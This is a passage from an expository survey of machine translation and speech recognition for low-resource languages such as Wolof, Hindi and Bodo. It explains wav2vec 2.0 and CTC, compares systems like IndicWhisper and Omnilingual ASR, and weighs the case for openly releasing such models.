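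Making a general model smaller hurts its translation more in languages with less text. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives automatic scores out of 100 for several sizes of Gemma 3. From the version with 12 billion parameters to the one with 1 billion, the score falls from 92 to 80 for English to German and from 72 to 50 for English to Bengali. A phone app or a charity with one old server can run only a small model, so a distilled translator like AI4Bharat's is still attractive in those cases.

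*Omnilingual MT* (2026), Meta's successor to NLLB-200, covers 1,600 languages, far more than NLLB-200. It comes in two designs, one that extends NLLB and one based on Llama. Meta found that the NLLB design was better for translating from languages with little or no training data, while the Llama design was competitive in larger languages. The smallest Llama version, with 1 billion parameters, did slightly worse than the larger versions in most languages, and the gap was widest in the hardest ones.

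A model can often work out the meaning of a sentence in an unfamiliar language from related languages, but it needs many more examples to write correct sentences in that language. One of the designs in *Omnilingual MT* can translate from almost any language but into only about 250. A speaker of a very small language could use it to write a message that outsiders can read, but could not have the reply translated back.

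Dedicated open models probably have their clearest lead in low-resource languages. In Hindi, German or Spanish, a good general model is likely to do about as well, and it can also follow instructions about tone or terminology. The evidence is weakest for Dogri, Santali and Bodo, because the comparison dates from 2023 and general models have improved a lot since. Testing current models on IN22 would help, although its sentences have been public for three years and may be in their training data.

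### Where translators fail

Many small languages have hardly any parallel text except the Bible. A model trained mainly on it may translate parables well but vaccination notices badly. AI4Bharat's data have a milder form of this problem because they lean toward news, and their smaller sources include government press releases and religious teaching. Meta addressed the problem by fine-tuning NLLB-200 on a small number of good translations from a new subject area, which worked in its tests.

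Automatic scores make it hard to tell how bad such problems are. IndicTrans2's chrF++ score in Kannada fell from 51.0 on general text to 33.8 on conversations, and Google's and Azure's fell to about 33 too. But IndicTrans2's COMET score fell only from 85.7 to 85.1. The human translators probably wrote the conversations in colloquial Kannada while the systems wrote more formally. If so, the systems preserved the meaning, but their translations would sound stiff in a chat.

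Translation systems also invent content. Costa-jussà and colleagues were especially worried about systems adding insults or obscenities that aren't in the original, which happens rarely but can do harm. To detect this, they compiled lists of offensive words in 200 languages. These lists don't catch an invented dose of medicine, which looks like ordinary text. Sometimes the output fails completely. One of Meta's distilled models scored 1.0 for translation into Santali, while the full model scored 25.5. A score of 1.0 means the output shared almost no characters with the reference translation, so it was probably in the wrong script.

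Gender errors often arise because languages mark gender in different places. A woman who says in Hindi that she is tired uses a feminine verb. The English "I'm tired" drops the gender but Marathi requires it, so a system that translates from Hindi to Marathi through English has to guess. The same happens with the polite and familiar forms of "you". All 455 million pairs that one could extract from BharatSetu have this weakness. Malik and colleagues list social bias and uneven dialect coverage as risks of their corpus, and Gala and colleagues leave bias in IndicTrans2 to future work, so neither project shows how common these errors are.

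Speakers grouped under one language label can also differ greatly. AI4Bharat chose one script per language for its human translations, usually the one Indian officials use most. For Sindhi, it chose Devanagari, but most Sindhi speakers live in Pakistan and write in Arabic script. On FLORES-200, which uses Arabic script for Sindhi, AI4Bharat's IndicTrans2 scored 44.9 for translation from English to Sindhi, and NLLB-200 scored 49.6.

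## Speech recognition

Translation and transliteration software needs typed text, which many speakers of these languages can't easily produce. *Vistaar* (Bhogale, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of people in India who can't read print at over 300 million. Most Wolof speakers never learned to spell their language at school. Automatic speech recognition turns speech into text, so a farmer can ask a language model a question by talking.

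Training a speech recognizer usually requires many hours of transcribed recordings, and transcribing is slow and expensive. Recordings without transcripts are much easier to find, since radio stations and YouTube channels produce them every day. In 2020, Meta (then Facebook) published wav2vec 2.0, a method for learning from recordings without transcripts. Most of the systems below use it in some form.

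### Learning from audio without transcripts

Pretraining with wav2vec 2.0 works like BERT's game of filling in hidden words, except that the hidden items are short stretches of sound:

1. A small network divides the raw audio into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 20 milliseconds, and turns each into a vector. Ten seconds of speech gives about 500 vectors.
2. A component called a quantizer assigns each vector to one of a limited number of sound units, which the model develops during training. In AI4Bharat's version, it picks one entry from each of two lists of 320, so there are 102,400 possible combinations.
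3. The training software hides some stretches of vectors. A transformer reads the sequence with these gaps and produces its own vector for every position, including the hidden ones.
4. At each hidden position, the model has to pick the true sound unit from 101 candidates. The other 100 are decoys, which the software takes from other hidden positions in the same recording.

The loss at a hidden position is

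loss = −ln [ exp(sim(c, q) / κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃) / κ) ]

Here c is the transformer's vector, q is the true unit, and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q̃. The function sim is cosine similarity, which AI4Bharat also used to mine translations. The constant κ, which is 0.1 in the original model, exaggerates the differences between candidates. If the true unit has a similarity of 0.8 and every decoy has 0.3, the model gives the true unit a probability of e^8 / (e^8 + 100 × e^3) = 60%, and the loss is 0.52. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of ln 101 = 4.6. A second term in the loss keeps the model from relying on only a few of its units.

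To predict hidden sounds well, the model has to learn which sounds tend to occur together. If the *b* in the Swahili word *kitabu* ("book") is hidden, the sounds on either side narrow down the possibilities. The model learns its units without labels, and they don't have to match letters. AI4Bharat found that similar sounds in different Indian languages shared units, which helps explain why pretraining on one language can help with another.

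### From sounds to letters

After pretraining, developers discard the quantizer and fine-tune the rest of the model on recordings with transcripts. They add a layer that gives a probability for each letter at every 20-millisecond step. Transcripts don't show when the speaker pronounced each letter, so developers use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a method from 2006 that considers every possible timing.

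CTC adds a blank symbol, written "–" here, which means that no new letter starts at that step. To turn a sequence of steps into text, the software first merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Take a recording of the Swahili word *na* ("and") that lasts only three steps, with these made-up probabilities:

| Symbol | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
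| a | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Five sequences turn into *na*: nna, naa, n–a, –na and na–. The probability of naa is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.224, and the five probabilities add up to 0.645. The loss is −ln 0.645 = 0.44, and training lowers it by making these sequences more likely. The blank also preserves double letters. The steps s, a, a, a would merge into *sa*, but s, a, –, a gives *saa* ("hour").

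A CTC model knows little about spelling beyond what it picks up from the transcripts. Developers therefore often combine it with a separate language model trained on ordinary text, and choose the transcript y with the highest value of

ln p(y from the audio) + α × ln p(y from the language model) + β × length of y

The developers tune α and β on recordings that they don't use for training or testing.

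### Word and character error rates

The standard measure of a speech recognizer is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the reference

The character error rate, which researchers also use for transliteration, applies the same formula to characters. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two Meta models that had no German in their transcribed training data. The speaker said "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), which has four words and 22 characters, counting spaces.

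| Output | Word errors | Word error rate | Character errors | Character error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vas comt als nekstes | 3 | 75% | 6 | 27% |
| was komt als nächstes | 1 | 25% | 1 | 5% |

A reader who knows German could understand either output, though a search engine would have trouble with the one in the upper row. Word error rates are also hard to compare across languages, because a longer word is more likely to contain a mistake. In tests by Singh and colleagues, Meta's largest model got a smaller share of characters wrong in Kannada (4.1%) than in Vietnamese (5.5%), but a larger share of words wrong in Kannada (18%) than in Vietnamese (13%), where words are short. Either rate can exceed 100% if a system inserts enough extra text.

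### IndicWav2Vec and the value of pretraining

*Towards Building ASR Systems for the Next Billion Users* (2021) describes how AI4Bharat used this method for IndicWav2Vec. The team collected 17,314 hours of audio in 40 languages from the Indian government's radio news service and from YouTube, where native speakers searched for clear recordings under a Creative Commons license. Training started from the weights of an English wav2vec 2.0 model. A model trained from scratch was still clearly worse after more training steps.

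To measure the effect of pretraining, the team trained a network of the same design without it. On one set of tests, pretraining lowered the word error rate from 48.1% to 17.8% in Hindi and from 78.8% to 13.8% in Nepali. In Sinhala, the rate fell from 37.0% to 24.3%, even though the pretraining audio contained no Sinhala.

The team also varied the amount of transcribed speech in Tamil, Gujarati and Telugu. The table shows the average word error rate for the three languages:

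| Transcribed speech per language | No pretraining | Pretrained | Pretrained, with a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | not tested | 39.1% | 20.3% |
| 10 hours | not tested | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| 20 hours | not tested | 24.1% | 14.6% |
| 40 hours | 39.7% | 22.0% | 13.8% |

With pretraining, one hour of transcripts was about as useful as 40 hours without it. The comparison is inexact because the pretrained model in this table has 317 million parameters and the other has 95 million. The team tried to train the larger model without pretraining, but its word error rate was still 82% after 180,000 steps.

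Adding a language model trained on written text reduced the need for transcripts even more. One hour of transcripts with a language model gave fewer errors than 40 hours without one. Part of this gain may not be real, since the official word list for these tests apparently included words from the test recordings. But replacing some transcription with written text is still useful for languages that have more text than transcribed speech, and text is much cheaper to collect.

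The reduction in transcribed speech needed was still smaller than in English, where ten minutes had been enough to bring the word error rate below 10%. The team also tried to reduce the need for transcripts by having its models transcribe 500 more hours per language and then training on the results. Error rates rose in every language, with Marathi's going from 12.2% to 24.2%, probably because the automatic transcripts contained too many mistakes.

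### IndicWhisper

For its next system, AI4Bharat started from Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight encoder–decoder speech model. OpenAI trained the original version on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts, mostly from the web. That data included little speech in Indian languages, and Whisper transcribed them poorly. Bhogale and colleagues collected 10,736 hours of transcribed speech in 12 Indian languages from public datasets and fine-tuned a separate copy of the 769-million-parameter Whisper for each language. They called the results IndicWhisper. About 60% of the hours came from All India Radio news bulletins, which earlier work had matched with their published texts. Hindi had 2,150 hours and Sanskrit 207.

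They also assembled 59 tests, each for one language and one type of recording. IndicWhisper had the lowest word error rate in 39 of them. It beat IndicWav2Vec in 45 and Google's commercial system in 57. These are the results for some of the Hindi tests:

| Hindi recordings | IndicWav2Vec | Google | Microsoft Azure | IndicWhisper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences read into a phone | 12.2% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
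| The same, with added background noise | 16.2% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| Professional speakers in a studio | 15.0% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Telephone recordings from a rural service | 42.1% | 59.9% | 42.3% | 26.8% |

IndicWhisper leads on the telephone recordings, but its training data included 100 hours from the same service. The other tests in the table also come from collections that supplied some of its training data. The commercial systems were probably not trained on data from these sources, so IndicWhisper's lead would likely be smaller on recordings from a new source.

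The choice of test also greatly affects how systems rank. When Bhogale and colleagues ranked 14 systems on recordings by volunteers and again on studio recordings, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.26. A company choosing a recognizer for a telephone service would learn almost nothing from a ranking based on studio speech.

### From MMS to Omnilingual ASR

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech project (MMS), released in 2023, extended wav2vec 2.0 to far more languages. Meta pretrained a model with about a billion parameters on roughly 500,000 hours of audio, then fine-tuned it on 45,000 hours of transcribed speech in about 1,100 languages. Most of the transcribed speech came from readings of religious texts, because few other recordings with matching text exist in so many languages.

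Omnilingual ASR, which Meta published in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which no earlier system had supported. Its developers pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoders of four sizes, from 317 million to 6.5 billion parameters, on 4.3 million hours of audio. They then fine-tuned the encoders on transcribed speech in 1,690 languages. They report using 120,710 hours of transcribed speech, but the sources they list add up to 177,700.

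Some of that speech came from African Next Voices, which Meta helped fund. Meta also paid local organizations to record speech in 348 languages that had few or no recordings. It aimed for ten hours per language from ten native speakers, and used about 3,350 hours for training. Speakers could choose from more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many acquaintances. They answered in their own words, and many wandered off the topic.

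Transcription was harder than recording. Some speakers were not used to writing their language, and some had no device that could type its script, so other people typed the transcripts or copied them from handwritten notes. The most common serious problem was a transcript that didn't match its recording. For 206 languages, Meta had one contractor's speakers check samples from another contractor, and found that 20 had the wrong language label. Arabic and Fula, which have many varieties, were especially difficult.

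Developers can choose between two designs. One adds a CTC layer to the encoder. The other adds a decoder with 1.2 billion parameters, which writes the transcript one character at a time, as a language model would. The table shows how the largest decoder version did, by the amount of transcribed speech in each language:

| Transcribed speech | Languages | Average character error rate | Languages with a rate below 10% |
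| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 3.1% | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | Under 5% | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 18.0% | 195 (36%) |

So "more than 1,600 languages" includes about 400 where the model gets at least one character in ten wrong. Most of those 400 have less than ten hours of transcribed speech. The rows also differ in more than hours. For many languages in the middle row, most of the recordings, including the test recordings, probably come from the MMS collection, which has only a few people per language reading clearly. Such recordings are easier to transcribe than conversation.

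The comparison with earlier systems depends on which languages it includes:

| Test | Earlier system | Its character error rate | Omnilingual ASR, largest version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read sentences, 81 languages | Whisper large-v3 | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Audiobooks, 8 European languages | Whisper large-v3 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Read sentences, 102 languages | MMS | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| MMS recordings, 1,143 languages | MMS | 2.1% | 1.9% |

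A few languages that Whisper handles very badly raise its average error rate across the 81 languages, but Omnilingual ASR also did better than Whisper in 65 of the 81. Its improvement over MMS is small for a model with over six times as many parameters, although MMS used a separate language model in these tests. Its main advantage over MMS is that it covers more languages.

Both designs sometimes recognize the sounds but write them in the wrong script. Meta therefore lets users of the decoder version specify the language and script. In one experiment, this lowered the character error rate on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, from 11.8% to 7.9%. Singh and colleagues found that the largest version got 46% of characters wrong in Hindi and 83% in Urdu, while MMS got about 9% and 10% wrong. Script confusion is the likely cause, because everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are nearly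 the same language but are written in different scripts.

### Languages missing from the training data

Developers usually have to fine-tune a speech recognizer to add a language. Meta also trained a version of the decoder that can attempt a new language from a few examples, without any change to its weights. In training, this version received several recordings with their transcripts, then had to transcribe another recording in the same language. Doing this across many languages taught it to work out from the examples how a language's sounds are spelled.

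To test this, Keren and colleagues left 32 languages out of the transcribed training data. The ordinary CTC version got 26.3% of characters wrong in these languages, and the ordinary decoder version 31.0%. The new version got 17.6% wrong with five examples and 14.4% with ten. Choosing examples similar in meaning to the target recording lowered the error rate by up to 11% compared with choosing them at random.

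A character error rate of 14.4% is too high for most uses. If the errors were spread evenly, a six-letter word would come out right only about 39% of the time. The model's ability to learn from examples is also limited. Even when all five examples were the target recording and its correct transcript, it got 10% to 16% of characters wrong. Half of the 32 languages were well-resourced ones like German, whose spelling has a lot in common with that of other languages in the training data.

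Results for unfamiliar languages are worse on Meta's new recordings. A model trained without these recordings got 47.0% of characters wrong in the languages they introduced, compared with 22.6% for a model trained with them. Neither model received examples at the time of use, and examples might have narrowed the gap. Still, a community that can record and transcribe several hours of speech should probably do so and use ten examples only as a stopgap.

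### One large model or many small ones

Goldfish showed that small models for single languages could predict text better than large multilingual ones. Three projects allow a similar comparison for speech, though all of their single-language models began as copies of a multilingual one.

Keren and colleagues fine-tuned their own models for 11 languages, using five to ten hours of transcribed speech for each. A 317-million-parameter version fine-tuned for Fulfulde, a Nigerian variety of Fula, got 16.4% of characters wrong, compared with 23.7% for the shared model of the same size and 26.8% for the largest shared model. Fine-tuning the small model took an hour on 32 processors, which would cost about $65 at a rental price of $2 an hour per processor. The fine-tuned model can also run on much cheaper hardware than the largest model.

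DONDO, from July 2026, includes both single-language models and five regional ones, such as one for Hausa, Wolof, Nigerian Pidgin, English and French. Azunre and colleagues' usual training settings gave poor regional models, so they trained most of these further with a learning rate ten times lower, which changed the weights less at each step. This cut the regional model's word error rate for Wolof from 24.4% to 14.9%, but the Wolof-only model's was 7.3%. The regional models did better than the single-language ones in six of 25 African languages. The largest improvement was for Fante, a language of Ghana, from 30.1% to 13.4%, probably because the same model was also trained on closely related Twi.

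BuzzASR, from September 2026, is a collection of single-language versions of Whisper for 102 languages. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper large-v3, which has 1.55 billion parameters, on at most about 100 hours per language. They made simple fine-tunes and versions with a new tokenizer and extra training on text. The new tokenizer helped most in the languages that Whisper's tokenizer handles worst. Whisper's tokenizer splits an average Amharic word into 11.7 tokens, while the new one splits it into 1.4. The character error rate in Amharic was 191% for Whisper, 49% after simple fine-tuning, and 9% with the new tokenizer and text training.

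| Single-language models | Shared model | Languages where the single-language model did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omnilingual ASR, 317 million parameters, fine-tuned | Same size | 11 of 11 |
| Omnilingual ASR, 317 million parameters, fine-tuned | Largest version | 6 of 11 |
| DONDO | DONDO's regional models | 19 of 25 |
| BuzzASR | Omnilingual ASR, 1 billion parameters | 60 of 102 |
| BuzzASR | Omnilingual ASR, largest version | 42 of 102 |

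The BuzzASR figures are slightly generous because they use whichever of the two fine-tuning methods did better on the test itself. Simple fine-tuning alone beat the billion-parameter Omnilingual model in 52 languages, and the fuller method alone beat it in 44. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they might have done better by starting from Omnilingual ASR.

Training many models automatically also produced some bad ones. BuzzASR beat the original Whisper in 77 languages, but the character error rate rose from 12% to 68% in Tamil and from 2% to 29% in Finnish. The researchers think fine-tuning was unstable in these cases and that more attempts might fix it. Anyone using such a collection should compare each model with the model it was fine-tuned from.

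Singh and colleagues trained ten models on two languages each. These models' error rates were typically about 1.25 times as high as those of separate models for each language, even for related pairs such as Polish and Russian. The main exception was Cantonese, when paired with Georgian.

The results favor pretraining one large model on many languages, then fine-tuning a copy for each language that matters. Many small models are less practical for a service that has to handle all the languages. At two bytes per parameter, 102 BuzzASR models would take up 316 gigabytes, and the largest Omnilingual model about 15. The service would also have to identify each caller's language before choosing a model.

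### Spontaneous, noisy and mixed speech

Most of these scores come from recordings of people reading aloud, and error rates are much higher when people talk freely. IndicWav2Vec's Hindi version got 12.2% of words wrong on sentences read into a phone. *Dialect Matters* (2026) reports that the model's best word error rate was 50.4% on an hour of Hindi from the Google-funded Project Vaani, whose recordings are spontaneous and often noisy. The model's results also varied a lot between dialects.

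Training only on religious readings makes the problem worse. Keren and colleagues trained one model on the MMS recordings alone and another on a mixture that also included less formal speech. Both training sets covered all the test languages. On read sentences from Wikipedia, the MMS-only model got 35.7% of characters wrong and the mixed model got 12.0% wrong. On Common Voice, the figures were 43.4% and 19.6%. However, the mixture included recordings from the same collections as the tests, which favored the mixed model.

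Azunre and colleagues also tested the DONDO models on the same kind of material they had trained them on, so DONDO's 7.3% word error rate in Wolof can't be compared with the 39% that both MMS and the largest Omnilingual model got in Singh and colleagues' tests. Nobody has published DONDO's results on those tests, but its error rate there would almost certainly be much higher than 7.3%.

Even a few hours of natural speech can help a lot. Meta's new recordings included 13 languages for which it already had transcribed speech. Adding the new recordings to the training data cut the character error rate on similar speech in these languages from 39.5% to 11.5%. This is a strong argument for recording people talking freely, as AfriVoices-KE did in Kenya, even where a large collection of read speech already exists.

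Background noise seems to be a smaller problem. Keren and colleagues sorted their test recordings by estimated noise, and error rates were nearly flat except in the noisiest few percent. So some of the difficulty with spontaneous speech must come from other things, such as hesitations, unfinished sentences and informal pronunciation. Few of the test recordings were as noisy as a busy market, however, so a recognizer may still fail there.

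Health workers in Nigeria already use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, according to Keren and colleagues. The largest version got 27% of words wrong in Singh and colleagues' Hausa tests, which consist mostly of sentences read aloud. A conversation between a nurse and a patient is likely to be harder to transcribe, so clinics should have someone check names, doses and numbers against the recording.

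Few of these tests measure how well the systems handle code-switching, mixing languages within a conversation or sentence. It is common in Dakar, where Wolof speakers borrow heavily from French, as Mbaye and colleagues note. DONDO's regional model covers both languages, but the user has to choose one before transcription starts. A Wolof-only model may write French words as if they were Wolof. Singh and colleagues suggest that multilingual models may handle mixed speech better, but they didn't test this. A team in Dakar could do so by transcribing a few hours of ordinary conversation and comparing both kinds of model on the recordings.

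## How well the case for open release holds outside English

The case for openly releasing models that work in languages such as Wolof, Khmer or Bodo rests on four premises:

1. Commercial providers serve speakers of these languages poorly.
2. Local developers can use what others publish.
3. Openness makes a country or community less dependent on a few foreign companies.
4. Publishing the models adds little risk.

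One of these premises can be false while another is true. Even if a closed model worked perfectly in Wolof, a phone company in Dakar might still want an open one so that its customers' conversations stay in Senegal.

### Whether commercial providers underserve these languages

Closed models usually get the best scores in the languages of people who can't pay much, although the Stanford group argued in 2021 that companies have little incentive to serve these people. For *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), professional translators extended five existing tests to 12 Southeast Asian languages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compiles results on seven tasks in 14 African languages. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) contains 13,207 questions in 11 Indian languages from a national exam for university teachers. Researchers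 at the telecommunications company Orange built a set of 63 tasks, 35 of which involve Wolof (Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues, 2026, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*).

| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics, 8 lower-resource Southeast Asian languages | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 96.4 | SEA-LION v4 27B, 83.8 |
| School science, the same languages | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 86.1 | SEA-LION v4 27B and Gemma 3 27B, 71.5 |
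| Seven tasks, 14 African languages | GPT-4.1, 67.0 | Gemma 3 27B, 52.6 |
| Exam questions, 11 Indian languages | Gemini 2.5, 58.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 43.1 |
| Understanding Wolof | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45 | Orange's Wolof-Qwen3-14B, 36 |

The closed models lead by 9 to 15 points, but part of the gap is due to the open models being older and small. Han and colleagues compared Gemini 3.7 Flash, from 2026, with open models such as Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024 and 2025. Most of the open models would also fit on one or two processors. A team that could run a model as large as Kimi K3 might face a much smaller gap.

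Whether the closed models are good enough depends on the language. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 on the school mathematics test in English and less than three points lower in languages such as Khmer and Javanese. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. No model got more than 53% of the exam questions right in Bodo or Santali. Santali has 7.7 million speakers but only about 800,000 words in FineWeb2. Han and colleagues also found that models reasoned better when told to work in English than in the language of the question. A student who wants to follow the steps in Lao may therefore get a worse answer.

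Local models often lose to general-purpose ones too, including open ones. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,471 short questions about Indian history, law, culture and other subjects. In English, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B answered 62.2% correctly and the Indian startup Sarvam's 30-billion-parameter model 48.7%. In Hindi, Gemma got 66.9% and Sarvam about 39%. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86.9% in English, but its lead is suspect because it wrote the questions and checked the answers. That doesn't explain Gemma's lead over Sarvam, and scoring by exact word matches put the models in almost the same order. *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models understand implied meaning in Indian languages, also found Gemma 4 31B ahead of Sarvam's much larger 105-billion-parameter model.

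Sarvam did better in *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests how well models turn questions into database queries. Its larger model scored 7.0 points lower in five Indian languages than in English, about the same drop as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5), while the older Gemma 3 27B dropped 18.6. Training on Indian languages can therefore make a model's performance more even across languages without making it the most accurate.

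These results weaken the case for spending public money on training a national model from scratch. They weaken the case for open release much less, because anyone can download and adapt the model that beat Sarvam's.

Open models do relatively better in speech recognition. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compares systems, including AI4Bharat's open recognizer IndicConformer and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on several collections of recordings. IndicConformer got 13.8% of words wrong in Hindi and Gemini 14.5%. In Kannada the figures were 28.4% and 32.9%, and in Konkani 53.5% and 80.9%, though the Konkani test had only 11 minutes of audio. But the ranking depends on the recordings. On another test, *Voice of India* (2026), Sarvam Audio made the fewest errors in 13 of 15 languages and IndicConformer ranked in the middle. Most systems got more than 20% of words wrong.

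Some commercial speech services don't support many of India's 22 scheduled languages. According to *Vimarsha* (2026), Deepgram covers 6, Amazon 10, Microsoft 13, OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe 15 and Gemini 3 Pro all 22. IndicConformer, an open model, also covers all 22. A Dogri speaker therefore has an open option and at least one closed one, but the largest cloud companies' standard services may not support Dogri.

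Commercial neglect may also be easing. OpenAI published a test of Indian culture in 12 languages in November 2025 (*Introducing IndQA*), and several closed labs signed the Gates Foundation's language commitment. But the smallest languages are still neglected. Azime and colleagues put every African language missing from FLORES-200, except Nigerian Pidgin, in their lowest category of readiness for safety testing, which leaves 58 of more than 2,000 languages in the higher categories. Mbaye and colleagues describe four of Senegal's six national languages, Serer, Diola, Mandinka and Soninke, as "essentially invisible" in a survey of research on African languages. Publishing weights won't help their speakers much until somebody collects text or speech to adapt a model with.

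### Reasons to want an open model anyway

A company or ministry may prefer a somewhat worse model because it is cheaper, works offline, keeps data in the country or is under the organisation's control. Orange's researchers write that commercial models are often too expensive for local use or incompatible with local data rules, and that access to powerful cloud services can be legally restricted in Senegal.

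Whether an open model is cheaper depends on how many people use it. Suppose each customer message comes with 1,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation, and the reply has 100. At the prices Somide used for GPT-5, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, one exchange costs about a third of a cent. Renting an H100 processor for a year at $2 an hour costs $17,520, the price of about five million exchanges. Orange's Wolof customer service is meant for several million people, so it could exceed that number in a year. A small charity probably won't, and it would also need someone to look after the server. Cheaper closed models raise the break-even point.

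Offline use is a strong reason to choose open models for narrow tools. IndicXlit fits on a phone, and a distilled translator fits on a laptop. Offline use is a weaker reason to choose an open model as a general assistant. Orange's smallest Wolof model has 0.6 billion parameters and could run on a phone, but it scored 12 out of 100 for understanding Wolof, compared with 36 for the largest.

Where the law requires data to stay in the country, that requirement may be the best reason for open release. A closed provider can sometimes comply by opening a local data center, which is more likely in India than in Senegal. Running an open model on a rented server in Europe would not comply.

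These considerations matter most when the open model is almost as good. Twelve Wolof speakers employed by Orange compared answers from five models without knowing which was which. From their choices, the researchers calculated that Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 67% chance of winning a comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, and Orange's model with 8 billion parameters 57%. When the annotators judged only the quality of the Wolof, the figures were 60%, 60% and 59%. The unadapted Qwen model that Orange had started from won 14% of the time overall. For customer service in Wolof, Orange's model is therefore somewhat less correct than the Gemini models but almost as fluent.

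### Whether local developers can use what others publish

Many organizations can now afford the computing needed to adapt a model. The table gives the size of several models at two bytes per parameter and the processor time needed to adapt them. The figures for Orange and AfriqueLLM are estimates based on the same rule as the earlier comparison of language models. The SEA-LION figures come from AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026).

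| Model | Size of the weights | Adaptation | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange's Wolof model, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | About 45 A100-hours | $90 |
| AfriqueLLM, Gemma 3 version, 12 billion parameters | 24 GB | About 5,000 A100-hours | $10,000 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 3,655 H200-hours | $11,000 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120 billion parameters | 240 GB | 5,973 H200-hours | $18,000 |

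The costs are based on $2 an hour for an A100 and $3 for the newer H200. They cover only the main training stage and leave out failed runs, later tuning and salaries, which probably cost more than the processors.

Orange's run was cheap because it used only 109 million tokens. The researchers could find just 13 million tokens of raw Wolof text, too little for continued pretraining, so they trained directly on instructions, dialogues and translations. Everything ran on a single machine with one or two processors.

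Very large models are expensive to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, which would fill the memory of 70 H100s. Renting them costs $140 an hour, or about $1.2 million a year. Storing each parameter in half a byte cuts this to 18 H100s and about $315,000 a year, usually with some loss of quality. Few universities in Senegal could afford either. Those that can't could still use the model through a hosting company, but they would lose the benefits of running it themselves.

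Further training of an open model can be worth the cost. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on about 26 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model's automatic translation score rose from 36.0 to 63.2, slightly above the 62.4 of NLLB-200, Meta's dedicated translation model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its mathematics score rose only from 9.3% to 14.8%. Training the 12-billion-parameter version on ordinary text alone lowered its mathematics score from 24.1% to 23.8%, but adding code, mathematics and translated text raised it to 30.9%.

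People also build on models they didn't make. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes smaller, faster versions of NLLB-200 for African languages including Wolof, and *OpenSeal* (2026) lists several Southeast Asian models adapted from Gemma and Qwen. Such derivatives are better evidence of use than download counts, because an automated system can download the same file thousands of times, whereas someone who publishes a derivative must have got the model working.

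But derivatives don't show that local developers can do this. The AfriqueLLM team works in Montreal, in Munich and at Microsoft, and Orange's researchers are in France. The evidence for local development is stronger in India, Singapore and Indonesia, which have larger technology industries and more public funding. Licenses can also restrict local developers. Orange is releasing its Wolof models only for non-commercial use, so a rival phone company in Dakar couldn't build a commercial service on them. It could, however, use the instruction data that Orange is publishing under open licenses.

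Evidence that ordinary people use the models is harder to find, and most of it comes from the models' developers. AI4Bharat says on its website that it translates content for the Supreme Court of India and that its transliteration simplifies searches for names and land records at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. It also says that its speech recognition enables voice payments through the National Payments Corporation of India. The website gives no dates, volumes or error rates for these uses. The list may be out of date, since the website also mentions Koo, a social network that shut down in 2024.

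These claims are plausible, since finding a name in land records written in several scripts is what a transliteration model is for. But the same description would fit a pilot with a few hundred users or a service that handles millions of searches. The court or the central bank could resolve this by publishing how often staff use the software and how often they correct it.

Other deployments have similar gaps. Orange is testing its models in internal customer-service pilots and hasn't reported how customers responded. In September 2026, Bodhan AI, an education center at IIT Madras, worked with AI4Bharat to launch four open-weight models for speech recognition, speech generation, translation and reading scanned text. Bodhan AI also announced a tutor that students can question in 22 languages. The Week's article on the launch describes how schools could use the models but doesn't report any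 actual use.

Independent evaluation would help, but the people who evaluate models often build them too. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), Indian developers report results on different tests, none of which has become a common standard. AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks launched a platform in August 2026 to evaluate AI systems in Indian conditions, as Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports. AI4Bharat knows the languages well, but it will be evaluating models that compete with its own. The most convincing evidence of its models' quality comes from rivals. In the SraVaani comparison, for instance, AI4Bharat's IndicConformer has a lower error rate than SraVaani's own model in Hindi, Assamese and Konkani.

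### Whether openness reduces dependence

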